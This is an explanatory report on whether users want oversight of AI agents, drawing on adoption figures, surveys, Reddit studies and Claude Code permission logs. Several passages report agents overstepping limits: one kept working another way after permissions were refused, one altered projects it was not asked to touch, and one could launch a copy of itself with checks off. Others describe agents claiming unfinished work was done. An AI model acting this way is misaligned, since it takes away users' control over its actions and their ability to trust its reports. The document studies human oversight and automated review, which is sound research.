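Meta's Muse, a mass-market agent that launched in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026, has done well even though it asks users for permission. This suggests that being asked is not what users mainly dislike. Muse can send emails, book travel, fill in forms and shop, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. TelecomTalk's *Meta Muse AI App Surges in Popularity* describes several layers of oversight. Users choose which services Muse connects to and what it may do there. It runs in a sandboxed virtual machine, and a separate security layer controls what it can reach online. It asks for approval before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something.

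Infobae's *Muse, app de IA de Meta, superó los 10 millones de descargas* (2026) reports estimates from Sensor Tower, a company that measures app use. Americans downloaded Muse 10 million times in its first 40 days, compared with 3.7 million times for ChatGPT's app in its first 40 days. After seven days, 30% of American users were still using Muse, and after 14 days, 23%, compared with averages of 19% and 16% for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

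Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in October that more than 10 million people had set up Muse accounts, as CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* reported. He also said that about 25% of users engaged with Muse daily, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta's Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. These figures are roughly consistent with Sensor Tower's estimate of 2.5 million daily users in mid-October.

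Some of this success came from Meta's promotion. Sensor Tower estimates that 39% of the company's advertising spending in October went on Muse, and Meta could also promote it to the 3.6 billion people who use its other apps every day. The comparison with ChatGPT also makes Muse look more successful than it was, because ChatGPT was a popular website for months before it had an app. Advertising explains the retention figures less well. People who install an app because of an advert are usually among the first to stop using it, so heavy promotion should have lowered retention. Even so, seven in ten users had stopped using Muse within a week, and it was less than two months old.

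These figures also count everyone who opens the app, whether or not they let it act. Zuckerberg said shopping was the most common use. TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta's latest AI agent*, from September, says that people mostly use AI agents to research products and then decide for themselves what to buy. These users may rarely see an approval prompt. It is unclear from reports of the investor call how much users buy. Asianet Newsable reports that more than a quarter of users average purchases over $200, while Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* gives $200 as the average purchase.

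The other big assistants provide weaker evidence. The Daily Upside's *Meta's Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result* notes that Apple's Siri AI and Google's Gemini Spark lack many of Muse's abilities, and that OpenAI offers its Dots agent only to high-paying customers. If few people use them to get things done, the missing abilities or the price could be the reason. ChatGPT and Claude have enormous audiences, but the retention figures cover every kind of use, including ordinary conversation, so they can't show whether the approval prompts in ChatGPT's chat mode or Claude's app drive people away. There seem to be no public figures on how often people let Amazon's Alexa+ act for them.

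### Services that refuse agents

An agent's reach also depends on whether other companies give it access. On 20 September, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon had blocked Muse from its store. According to TechCentral.ie, Amazon had first asked Meta to keep Muse off the store, and Meta refused.

Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself as an agent when it made purchases. SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its marketplace* explains that Amazon's terms require agents to do so by adding a line of text to their web requests. Amazon also objected that Muse could look through customers' account pages and purchase histories. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* quotes Meta's statement at the launch that Muse uses passwords from secure storage without seeing them.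 That protects the password but doesn't address the complaint about purchase histories.

Amazon also has a commercial interest, because it has its own shopping agents. TechCentral.ie reports that Amazon admits no outside agents, so Muse would have gained nothing by identifying itself. Amazon earlier sued the AI company Perplexity over a similar agent. SC Media reports that the court dismissed the case but left Amazon free to block agents that break its terms.

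Websites can easily turn away an agent that openly identifies itself, but an agent that uses its owner's browser and logins on a home computer is probably harder to distinguish from the owner. Some people may therefore find that OpenClaw can do things a mass-market agent like Meta's Muse can't, and Meta couldn't close that gap by reducing Muse's approval prompts.

### What adoption reveals about preferences

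Even the highest figure in circulation for OpenClaw, 3.2 million monthly users, is far below Muse's 10 million accounts. The two products differ in too many ways for OpenClaw's popularity to show that people reject approval prompts, or for Muse's larger count to show that they want them.

| | OpenClaw | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | The user's computer or a rented server | Meta's virtual machine |
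| Reach | Local files, commands and whatever services the user connects | Gmail, calendars, OpenTable and websites that admit it |
| Personal context | Memory in text files the user can edit | Includes the user's Facebook and Instagram content |
| Model | The user's choice | Meta's Muse Spark |
| Price | Free program, but the user usually pays for the model | Free within limits, then $20 or $100 a month |
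| Setup | Installation and configuration | A phone app, also available inside WhatsApp |
| Approval prompts | None by default for commands | Before emails and purchases |

The Muse prices and connections come from The Business Times' *Meta's new Muse AI app tops charts, draws strong reviews*. Muse's Mac app can also read files, notes and emails on the computer if the user permits it, according to ClawBeat's *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), an automated summary of a news article.

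Muse's adoption is evidence that millions of people will try an agent that asks before it spends their money or writes to someone in their name, and that a fair number will keep it for at least two weeks. So a product can attract and keep users with a few well-placed prompts. Muse's adoption can't show how those people would react to a prompt for every click, or whether they would have preferred no prompts at all.

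Some OpenClaw users seem to have wanted limits on the agent. *Agents Unleashed* reports that Mac minis, Apple's small desktop computers, sold out in early 2026 as hobbyists looked for a separate machine to run it on. Part of the attraction was a computer that could stay on all night. But a separate machine also keeps the agent away from the files on its owner's main computer, so these buyers were paying hundreds of dollars for something close to a sandbox. The agent could still act on its own, but it had access to less, which is hard to explain if the buyers wanted no oversight.

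### Have users moved to safer rivals?

The most revealing evidence would be data on whether OpenClaw users switched once a more closely supervised product could do the same work. ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026), an automated summary of a blog post, claims that something like this switch happened as OpenAI, Microsoft and Tencent built similar features into their products. It gives no data on switching, however, and also cites OpenClaw's instability, its security holes and the cost of running a model around the clock, any of which could have driven users away without making them want more supervision.

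The timing doesn't suggest that OpenClaw users moved to Muse in large numbers. OpenClaw's traffic on OpenRouter fell most steeply in April, five months before Muse existed, and it grew after Muse launched. This is only weak evidence that the two don't compete, because OpenClaw has many users in China, where Muse isn't available, and traffic from a few heavy users could mask the loss of many light ones.

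Some of the traffic may have gone to another open-source agent instead. By 24 August, Codesota's *OpenRouter apps* (2026) ranked Hermes Agent first, with 41.29 trillion tokens over 30 days, more than twice OpenClaw's total in early April. Nobody has shown that Hermes Agent's users came from OpenClaw. If many did, they kept the ability to run the agent themselves and pick its model, which Muse doesn't offer. They might have avoided Muse for that reason even if it had no approval prompts.

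## What users say: posts, interviews and surveys

Traffic figures show that many people kept running OpenClaw or something like it, but not why. Users have given their reasons on Reddit, in interviews and in questionnaires. Most want an agent that can do more and interrupts them less, and very few seem to want one that nobody can limit or check.

### What OpenClaw users write about

Ma and colleagues assembled the largest collection of these accounts. They used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to label first-hand Reddit posts about OpenClaw written between 31 January and 26 April 2026. For each post, the model identified one human value at stake, such as privacy or affordability, and the part of the agent it concerned. It also labelled whether the author described the value as supported or undermined, and any consequence the author mentioned. The final dataset has 73,093 posts covering 21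 values. They excluded more than 100,000 other first-hand posts, nearly all because the model couldn't give them a complete set of labels.

Autonomy was the most common value, at 19.9% of posts, followed by dependability at 19.8% and affordability at 14.0%. Autonomy here belongs to a group of values about the user's own goals and state of mind while the agent works, so a post can count as autonomy without any objection to supervision. The wish to control the agent is a separate category under reviewability.

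| Group of values | What it covers | Posts with the value met |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous operation | The user's goals and state of mind while the agent acts | 77.3% |
| Reviewability | Seeing, approving and answering for what the agent does | 53.9% |
| Affordable operation | The money and resources a run uses | 47.9% |
| Dependable operation | Whether the agent keeps working and can be repaired | 46.9% |
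| Bounded reach | What the agent may access, and who controls that | 44.4% |
| Equitable access | Who is able to use the agent at all | 42.8% |

The users who wrote about autonomous operation were mostly pleased, usually because it saved them time rather than because it produced better work. One wrote, "Giving OpenClaw a pair of hands has freed up my hands!" Many then gave the agent more access, and one was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it.

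Most posts about bounded reach were unhappy. Users who described a risk were mostly worried about access they had already granted, and seldom about damage the agent had done. This suggests that at least some OpenClaw users care about limits. But the percentages that Ma and colleagues report imply that only about one post in ten concerned bounded reach, and another one in ten concerned reviewability. Users wrote much more about whether the agent worked and what it cost.

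One user discovered that the agent's heartbeat was running an expensive model 48 times a day just to check whether anything was scheduled. Another complained that the agent kept planning and never acted, however often they approved the plan. People rarely gave up after failures like these. They changed the model, moved the agent to another machine or trusted it with less.

The labels are reasonably reliable, though the published scores are probably too high. In a check of 400 posts, the model's labels matched the human coders' at least 90% of the time. But the coders saw the model's labels before entering their own, and the team had used the same 400 posts to develop its categories.

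The posts also come from early adopters who chose to write about their experience. Ma and colleagues couldn't tell which posts had the same author, so 19.9% of posts may come from a much larger or smaller share of people. Because they only observed what people wrote, they don't claim that any feature of OpenClaw caused the satisfaction or the complaints.

### Checks before, during and after a run

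Ma and colleagues divide human oversight into gates (standing limits), records (logs to read afterwards) and requests (approval prompts). Users may want some of these and not others.

Users were content with controls that limited what their agents could do or showed what they had done. One ran OpenClaw on a rented server to keep it away from their files. Another had one rule for outgoing work: "nothing sends without a human". This rule takes some of the user's time, but only for the one decision that matters, whether to send the work. A third switched to an interface that displayed every action the agent took, and called it "a huge sanity saver".

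Permission requests annoyed some users. A Mac mini owner wanted to know how to stop the agent asking permission to do things they had just told it to do, and assumed they had set it up wrong. Another user ran OpenClaw on a machine with no screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared, and had to keep a browser window open to authorise each step by hand. Ma and colleagues conclude that a request becomes a burden when it concerns something the user has already decided or appears where the user can't answer it. They think these conditions matter more than how often the agent asks.

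This conclusion rests on one researcher's close reading of 240 excerpts, 40 of them about reviewability, rather than on all 73,093 posts. The model didn't label posts by whether a check came before, during or after a run, so nobody has counted how many users share the pattern. The claim that frequency matters less is especially uncertain because nobody varied how often the agent asked.

People who wrote about checks were more satisfied than average. Among the roughly 2,000 posts about approval gates and other points where a user steps in, 67.7% described the value as met, compared with 54.6% of all posts. But OpenClaw runs commands without asking by default, so many of these people had presumably chosen to turn the checks on.

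In 1,914 posts, the main consequence was the effort of watching, checking and managing the agent, and only 29.4% of these posts described the value as met. The share was below half for every group of values, from 46.9% for autonomous operation down to 10.3% for equitable access. Ma and colleagues interpret this as a burden of delegation itself, whatever the form of oversight, so it may not show that users hate supervising.

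Part of the explanation may be that people who mention effort are usually complaining about it, as are people who mention their bill (posts about money and other resources scored 34.7%). Some of the effort also comes from unreliable agents. A person who rechecks every job because the agent sometimes reports unfinished work as done would gain more from a dependable agent than from one that never asks.

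Professional programmers describe similar preferences. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, most of whom used Claude Code, and then surveyed 115. Of the respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 50.5% set limits before a run and 52.3% check the result at the end. Only 30.8% review changes step by step, and 40.2% sometimes let the agent run with little active monitoring.

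But 69.2% also interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works. They evidently don't mind getting involved when they choose the moment, whereas the software determines when an approval prompt appears.

When asked what they would change, 57.9% of respondents wanted lasting logs of the agent's activity and 56.1% wanted finer control over what it can reach. One respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to monitor them constantly. A product with these limits would be safer and, for this person, no less appealing. However, 22.4% of respondents refuse to give blanket permission and would rather answer each request.

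### What people let an agent do

Salerno and colleagues also asked which requests people were more or less willing to allow. These are the answers of the 107 respondents who had noticed agents asking for permission, or weren't sure whether they had:

| Response | Circumstance or type of access | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to allow | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| | A controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
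| | A clearly limited scope | 81.3% |
| | A tool or vendor they trust | 57.0% |
| | Safeguards against risky actions | 55.1% |
| Less likely to allow | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| | A request that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never allow | Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| | Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| | Administrator control of the machine | 56.1% |
| | Deleting files | 23.4% |

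An OpenClaw inbox agent therefore needs access that most of these programmers say they would never give. The contrast is probably smaller than it looks, because they were thinking about coding agents, which rarely need access to email, and they are wary of requests that don't fit the task. Some might answer differently about an agent that sorts their email.

Users also care whether they can undo an action. One interviewee keeps backups and uses Git, a system that stores earlier versions of files, to recover from an agent's mistakes. When an agent proposes deleting something, this interviewee asks it why and prefers to delete the item personally. Salerno and colleagues suggest that approval prompts should state whether an action can be reversed, and that the strongest warnings should be kept for irreversible actions.

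Giving an agent access doesn't settle how it should use that access. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and the agent changed other projects too. Another refused several permission requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach still respected the refusals.

The closest evidence on personal data comes from *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 205 Americans online and excluded two for invalid responses. Participants imagined they were training a futuristic personal assistant and saw 20 situations in which the assistant requested data for a task. In each, they chose whether it could always share the data, share it this time but ask again next time, not share it this time but ask again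 next time, or never share it.

On average, participants chose "always" for 33.8% of decisions and "never" for 10.7%. The share of "always" answers ranged from 22.2% for finance to 55.6% for entertainment. For requests to use email for a work task, 27.7% of answers were "always" and 53.6% were "yes, but ask me next time".

People say they want the agent to ask for permission. But a question is easy to answer in a paid online study, because the participant has nothing else to do. The same question is much more annoying at dinner, or for the thirtieth time that day. Wu and colleagues also asked about privacy at the start, to make participants more careful, and attached a warning to every permission question. People probably want to be asked less than these answers suggest.

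Participants shared a lot of data despite the warnings. In a quarter of the situations, the assistant asked for data it didn't need. Participants shared this unneeded data 78.2% of the time when they thought it was necessary, and more than a third of the time even when they correctly judged it unnecessary. But they withheld social security numbers 46.3% of the time even though the task required them. None of this was their real data, so some may have put less thought into sharing it than they would at home.

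### Fatigue, trust and deadlines

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of programmers said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing the same kinds of request. Another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using a fast tool.

Deadlines make this worse. An interviewee with three hours to deliver something described having the agent generate the code, testing whether it worked and shipping it without reading it. Such a test is far better at catching broken code than at catching code that works but also does something extra.

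Trust also reduces scrutiny, and 31.8% of respondents supervise an agent less once it has proved reliable. That is sensible if the next task resembles earlier ones, but good past work is weak evidence about rare dangers such as prompt injection. People can also trust an agent without believing everything it reports. One interviewee trusted the tool but doubted that it did what it claimed, and 62.6% of respondents had such doubts.

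Survey respondents' answers about their own diligence are not very consistent. While 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. In Claude Code's logs, users approved 93% of permission prompts, although a careful reader could also approve most of them. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understand what their agents do, while almost half of the interviewees said they understood only partly or not at all. The survey and interviews covered different people, but ticking "full understanding" is also much easier than explaining to a researcher what the agent does behind the scenes.

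This is a problem for products that learn what a user wants from past approvals. Wu and colleagues built a model that predicted their participants' data-sharing decisions with 85.1% accuracy. With no history of a participant's decisions, it reached 66.9%, and answers to one to four earlier queries improved that by 10.8%. Such a model could spare people many prompts, but Salerno and colleagues warn that a repeated "allow" may come from tiredness or haste. A model trained on a tired user's clicks would learn to approve things the user never considered, and its measured accuracy would still be high because it is tested against the same clicks.

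### Perceived benefits and perceived risks

OpenClaw users in one survey reported some sense of risk but, on average, planned to keep using the program, which is evidence against the idea that people run loosely supervised agents because they don't know about the dangers. In *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework*, Du (2026) surveyed 436 people who had already used OpenClaw. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.18 for perceived risk and 3.21 for privacy concern, both slightly above the midpoint, and 3.90 for intention to continue using OpenClaw.

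The framework in the title assumes that beliefs about a product produce feelings about it, and that those feelings produce an intention to use it or not. Du tested this with structural equation modelling, which uses survey answers to estimate the strength of relationships that the researcher has specified in advance.

| Path | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Advantage over other tools → favourable attitude | 0.32 |
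| Perceived intelligence → favourable attitude | 0.27 |
| Perceived personalisation → favourable attitude | 0.21 |
| Favourable attitude → intention to continue | 0.49 |
| Perceived risk → distrust | 0.28 |
| Privacy concern → distrust | 0.24 |
| Difficulty understanding how it works → distrust | 0.19 |
| Distrust → intention to continue | −0.22 |

Multiplying the coefficients along a path gives its total effect in the model. If the coefficients are standardised, a user who rates OpenClaw's advantage one standard deviation higher has an intention to keep using it that is about 0.16 standard deviations higher (0.32 × 0.49). For a user who rates its risk one standard deviation higher, that intention is about 0.06 standard deviations lower (0.28 × −0.22). Perceived benefits therefore seem to affect whether users stay more than perceived risks do.

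The survey probably understates how much risk matters to people in general, because anyone too worried to install OpenClaw couldn't take part. The link between attitude and intention is also less informative than it looks, because someone who agrees that "using OpenClaw is a good idea" will nearly always agree that they intend to keep using it. Since everyone answered all the questions at once, the assumption that attitude shapes intention comes from the theory. The influence may also run the other way, with people talking themselves into liking a program they have already decided to keep.

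Du asked nothing about approval prompts, which is a bigger gap for anyone who wants to know about oversight. The statements about advantage concern efficiency, productivity and benefits over alternative tools. A user could agree with all of them because OpenClaw can access more accounts than its rivals, or because it requires approval less often.

Some Reddit users knew the dangers in detail. One user quoted by Ma and colleagues counted 14 published vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, eight of them critical. The same user described a default that exposed OpenClaw's control panel to the internet and listed four protections that users had to add themselves. Another was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools". If people like this tolerate weak oversight, ignorance of the dangers can't explain it, though they could still be wrong about how likely a loss is. None of these studies compared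 users' beliefs about the risk with how often things went wrong.

### What the general public says

Most Americans are far from running a personal agent. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 51% of adults didn't use chatbots at all in February and only 24% used them every day. Most adults also expected AI to put their personal information at risk.

The public's objection to unsupervised AI depends heavily on the stakes. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*, based on a March 2026 survey of 2,500 adults, found that Americans were comfortable with AI doing impersonal or boring jobs such as proofreading. They were much less comfortable with it handling their finances or doing their taxes.

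Probably the best poll on supervision itself is about medicine. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June for *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*. People were generally open to AI doing administrative and medical tasks, but largely didn't want it operating without human oversight. For tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, 60% were uncomfortable with AI, twice as many as were comfortable. These results don't fully apply to personal agents, because a patient has to accept a system the hospital chose, while an OpenClaw user picks the agent and can switch it off.

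Polls on shopping come closer to what personal agents do, but their results conflict. ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* reports that 69% would let AI buy something without approving the individual purchase. Hale's (2026) *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* describes an Accenture study in which only one in ten consumers trusted agents to complete transactions without approval.

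The wording probably accounts for much of the difference. Someone who would let AI reorder washing powder, and nothing else, counts towards the 69% but may well not "trust AI agents to complete transactions", which sounds like a general policy. Croud, the marketing agency that commissioned the survey behind the 69%, also had an interest in the answer and published the result without a margin of error.

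*40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Channel V Media survey of 7,675 people. Although 40% would let agents act for them, only 18% called agents a good idea, so many of those willing to allow it apparently aren't enthusiastic.

The same survey found that 8% of American adults use agentic AI. A month later, the fraud-prevention company SEON found that 68% use an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week, according to The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents*. The second figure is hard to believe if "agent" means software that acts on a user's behalf, since fewer than half of adults used any chatbot in February. Many respondents probably counted ordinary chatbots, which makes their answers a poor guide to how people feel after delegating a task to an agent.

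SEON's other questions are more useful. Half of the respondents were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details, even for a purchase they had requested, and only 15% would share financial information. When asked what would increase their trust, 50% chose human support when something goes wrong and 42% chose the ability to reverse mistakes. Some shopping services already let customers reverse an agent's purchase. ConsumerAffairs notes that Amazon's assistant can buy an item automatically, without an approval prompt, when it falls to a price the customer has set. The customer then has 24 hours to cancel.

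Enthusiasts and the public disagree about how much to entrust to an agent. One OpenClaw user wanted to give the agent a debit card with money on it, while half the public is uncomfortable with an agent using their card details even for a purchase they requested. But the two groups seem to favour similar conditions, as American shoppers and European and Brazilian programmers both prefer low stakes, limited access and mistakes they can undo.

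Experience may explain some of the disagreement. *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?* (Webster, 2026) reports that people with more AI experience, and people under more pressure, are ready to hand over control sooner. Wu and colleagues also found that participants who knew and used AI more were more willing to share data. If experience reassures people, the public will come to resemble today's enthusiasts as agents spread. But trusting people may simply take up AI earlier, and the public could then stay cautious for a long time. Early users also differ from the public in education, income and occupation. In Du's survey, 59.2% of respondents had postgraduate degrees, and the National Law Review's *AI Agents Need More Than Curiosity* describes adoption as concentrated among higher-income, highly educated and white-collar people.

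### Which explanations these accounts favour

Of the six rival explanations, capability and saved attention get the most support. OpenClaw users write about what the agent does for them and keep extending its reach, and those who see a bigger advantage over other tools are more likely to keep using it. Their complaints about oversight are mostly about having to respond to approval requests. Many programmers voluntarily set limits in advance and ask for better logs, which fits a wish to save attention better than a dislike of control.

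There is also some evidence that people misjudge the risks. They share data an agent doesn't need, and they probably overrate their own vigilance. Ownership comes up less often, although one Reddit user kept internal material on locally run models, and others switched models or hosts freely. It is almost impossible to judge the novelty explanation from the Reddit posts because they end on 26 April, just as OpenClaw's traffic was falling from its peak. The posts barely mention slow or restrictive employers, and surveys of employees are a better source on them.

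People's accounts of their motives can be unreliable even when they are sincere. Because of OpenClaw's default, someone who would have loathed approval prompts may never have seen one, and so had no reason to complain about them. The small number of complaints therefore doesn't show that users would accept more prompts. Few posts praise the lack of prompts either, but this is equally uninformative, because people seldom comment on an interruption that didn't happen.

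People also tend to give reasons that sound respectable. It is easier to write that an agent makes you more productive than to admit you didn't bother to read the warnings, though both can be true of the same person. Acquisti and Grossklags described a gap between how much people say they value privacy and how little they do to protect it. The 58.9% of programmers who said they would never let an agent access their email should therefore be treated with caution, because some of them probably would if it saved them an hour a day.

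## What usage logs show

Usage logs record what programmers clicked, whatever they may say in surveys about paying close attention to permissions. The most detailed public figures come from Claude Code. They are better evidence of choice than OpenClaw's popularity because, in the period the logs cover, Claude Code asked for permission by default and OpenClaw did not, so people who ran Claude Code without prompts had usually done something to remove them.

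### Auto-approve and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with other agents built on the company's models. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran Claude Code on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic sees the gradual rise as a sign of growing trust, but adds that some users may simply have been changing the default setting to suit their preferences.

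The rise may also come from who kept using the product. These figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Users that keen may have wanted auto-approve from the start, while more cautious users may have stopped after a few sessions.

Experienced users also interrupt more. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.) Anthropic attributes this to experienced users letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong, while new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to stop it midway. If so, users still supervise the agent as they gain experience, but in a different way. This fits the survey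 by Salerno and colleagues, in which most programmers said they step in while an agent works.

However, the two trends are averages over many sessions, and Anthropic's post doesn't include an interruption rate for auto-approved sessions alone. Some of the extra interruptions could come from sessions where users were still approving actions by hand. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. Experienced users still interrupt only 9% of turns, which is why the news site The Decoder reported that they "don't intervene much more often".

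In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% they stopped an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. These users were steering the work, not necessarily watching for security problems such as a stolen password.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in an independent set of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to public logging. Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns. Much more often, they waited for the agent to finish and then objected. About 46% of their prompts corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. This rate was about the same in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the programmer kept, so people who hand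 over nearly all the coding still look at the results.

But an automated scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded changes, compared with 0.12 in changes humans wrote themselves. Users seem good at noticing when a program doesn't do what they wanted, but much worse at noticing when it also does something unsafe.

The two studies conflict on how often Claude Code asks for clarification. Anthropic found that it stops to ask more often than users interrupt it, while Baumann and colleagues found that it asks in only about 3% of turns. They may have counted different things, but it would be unwise to assume that the agent reliably asks when it is unsure.

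### Longer runs and the "deployment overhang"

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length in Claude Code, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median turn took about 45 seconds throughout.

Anthropic concludes that people give its models less autonomy than the models could handle, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". The time users let the agent work per turn grew smoothly rather than jumping with each new model, which suggests that capability wasn't the only limit and that users had been holding existing models back. Anthropic also cites METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December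 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

The comparison with METR is weaker than it sounds, as Anthropic partly acknowledges. METR's five hours is the time a person would need for the task, so an agent that finished it in 20 minutes would appear in the logs as a 20-minute turn, even if its user had given it complete freedom. The agent would also fail at tasks of that length about half the time, which is a good reason to supervise it.

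Long turns don't necessarily mean much trust, either. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code data from the software company's customers, puts the 99.9th percentile of turn length at 94 minutes. In 83% of the longest turns, a person was active for no more than 30% of the time. But one agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish. Jellyfish also found that the longest turns rose above 150 minutes during early adoption of a new model, Opus 4.7, then settled near 90. This makes smooth growth look less like a general rule, though it doesn't refute Anthropic's finding for an earlier period.

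In Anthropic's data, the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and many existing users were returning from holiday to more narrowly defined work. Turn length therefore depends on who uses the agent, what they use it for, and how much they trust it.

### Approvals, allow-rules and bypass mode

Anthropic published more figures in August 2026, when it announced that automated review would become the default on most plans. Each figure has a different base, so together they are weaker evidence of a near-collapse in supervision than they first appear.

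| Figure | What Anthropic counted |
|---|---|
| 97% approved | Permission prompts in Claude Code (93% in an earlier post) |
| 39% rejected | Plans that Claude presented for approval |
| 49.5% | Active command-line users who had manually written an allow-rule for shell commands, as of June 2026 |
| 62% | Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command |
| 25% | Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode |

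The 97% approval rate covers only prompts that people saw. Reading a file doesn't trigger a prompt, nor does running a command that an allow-rule already covers, and sessions in bypass mode produce hardly any prompts. The rate therefore applies to people who still had prompts switched on, and to actions they hadn't already allowed.

The 62% counts someone who clicked "don't ask again" once for a harmless test the same as someone who runs everything in bypass mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, that click permanently allows one shell command in one project folder. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a person who starts ten a day counts ten times as much as a person who starts one.

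Allow-rules range from narrow to nearly unlimited. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, through which an agent can do almost anything. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active command-line users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they cover all active users, nearly everyone with a rule has a dangerously broad one. If they cover only users with a rule, about 24% of active users do. The share of users with any allow-rule was growing by roughly one percentage point a week.

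Some of these users may not realize how much they have allowed. A programmer who permits Python commands is probably thinking of the script on the screen, not every script the agent might write later. But Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a "sizable minority" of users in OpenAI's internal traffic, who should know better, also allowed every command beginning with "python". One user's settings let the agent start another copy of itself with all checks off.

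The security company UpGuard (2026) found extensive permissions in 18,470 Claude Code settings files that people had put on GitHub. Many let the agent download material from the web and read, write or delete files without asking. People who publish their settings files may be less careful than average, but the finding doesn't depend on Anthropic's account of its own users.

### Why people reject plans but approve commands

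Users reject plans 13 times as often as they reject permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex. The difference shows that users are willing to refuse an agent, and often do when they have an opinion on the question.

Users see a plan in ordinary language before the work starts, and rejecting it can save an hour of work in the wrong direction. A permission prompt appears during the work, covers only one step, and usually shows a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a Python setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The prompt doesn't show that code, so even an attentive user couldn't make an informed decision from it.

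But a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9% of them all. In the deployment snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues describe, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, and OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720, or about 99%. Judged by approval rate alone, it would seem even more careless than Claude Code's users. To measure attention, researchers need an action they know is dangerous, as in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers.

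The 39% also doesn't measure how well people spot danger, because someone may reject a safe plan if they prefer a different database. The gap between 3% and 39% therefore reflects at least three things: how easily people can judge the question, how much their answer changes the result, and how tired they are of answering.

People are also selective about what they check. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how they review an agent's code and approve its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. A programmer who reads every line of the finished code can still miss that the agent opened a file of passwords while writing it.

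Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This is evidence against the idea that people skip checks because they haven't heard of the risks, although developers who review less closely may also run into more incidents. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, over half of the responses were requests for firmer boundaries, more visible behaviour or reversible actions.

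### Harm under manual and automated review

Anthropic also compared the harm in real sessions with manual approval and with automated review. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm rated 7 or above, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, counted as serious. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under automated review.

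This comparison is weak because it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and Anthropic's systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automated ones. At the published rates, 63 manual sessions and 72 automated ones would contain serious harm, so automated review would have the worse overall rate. The same would be true whenever the systems flagged automated sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates or the number of sessions behind either percentage.

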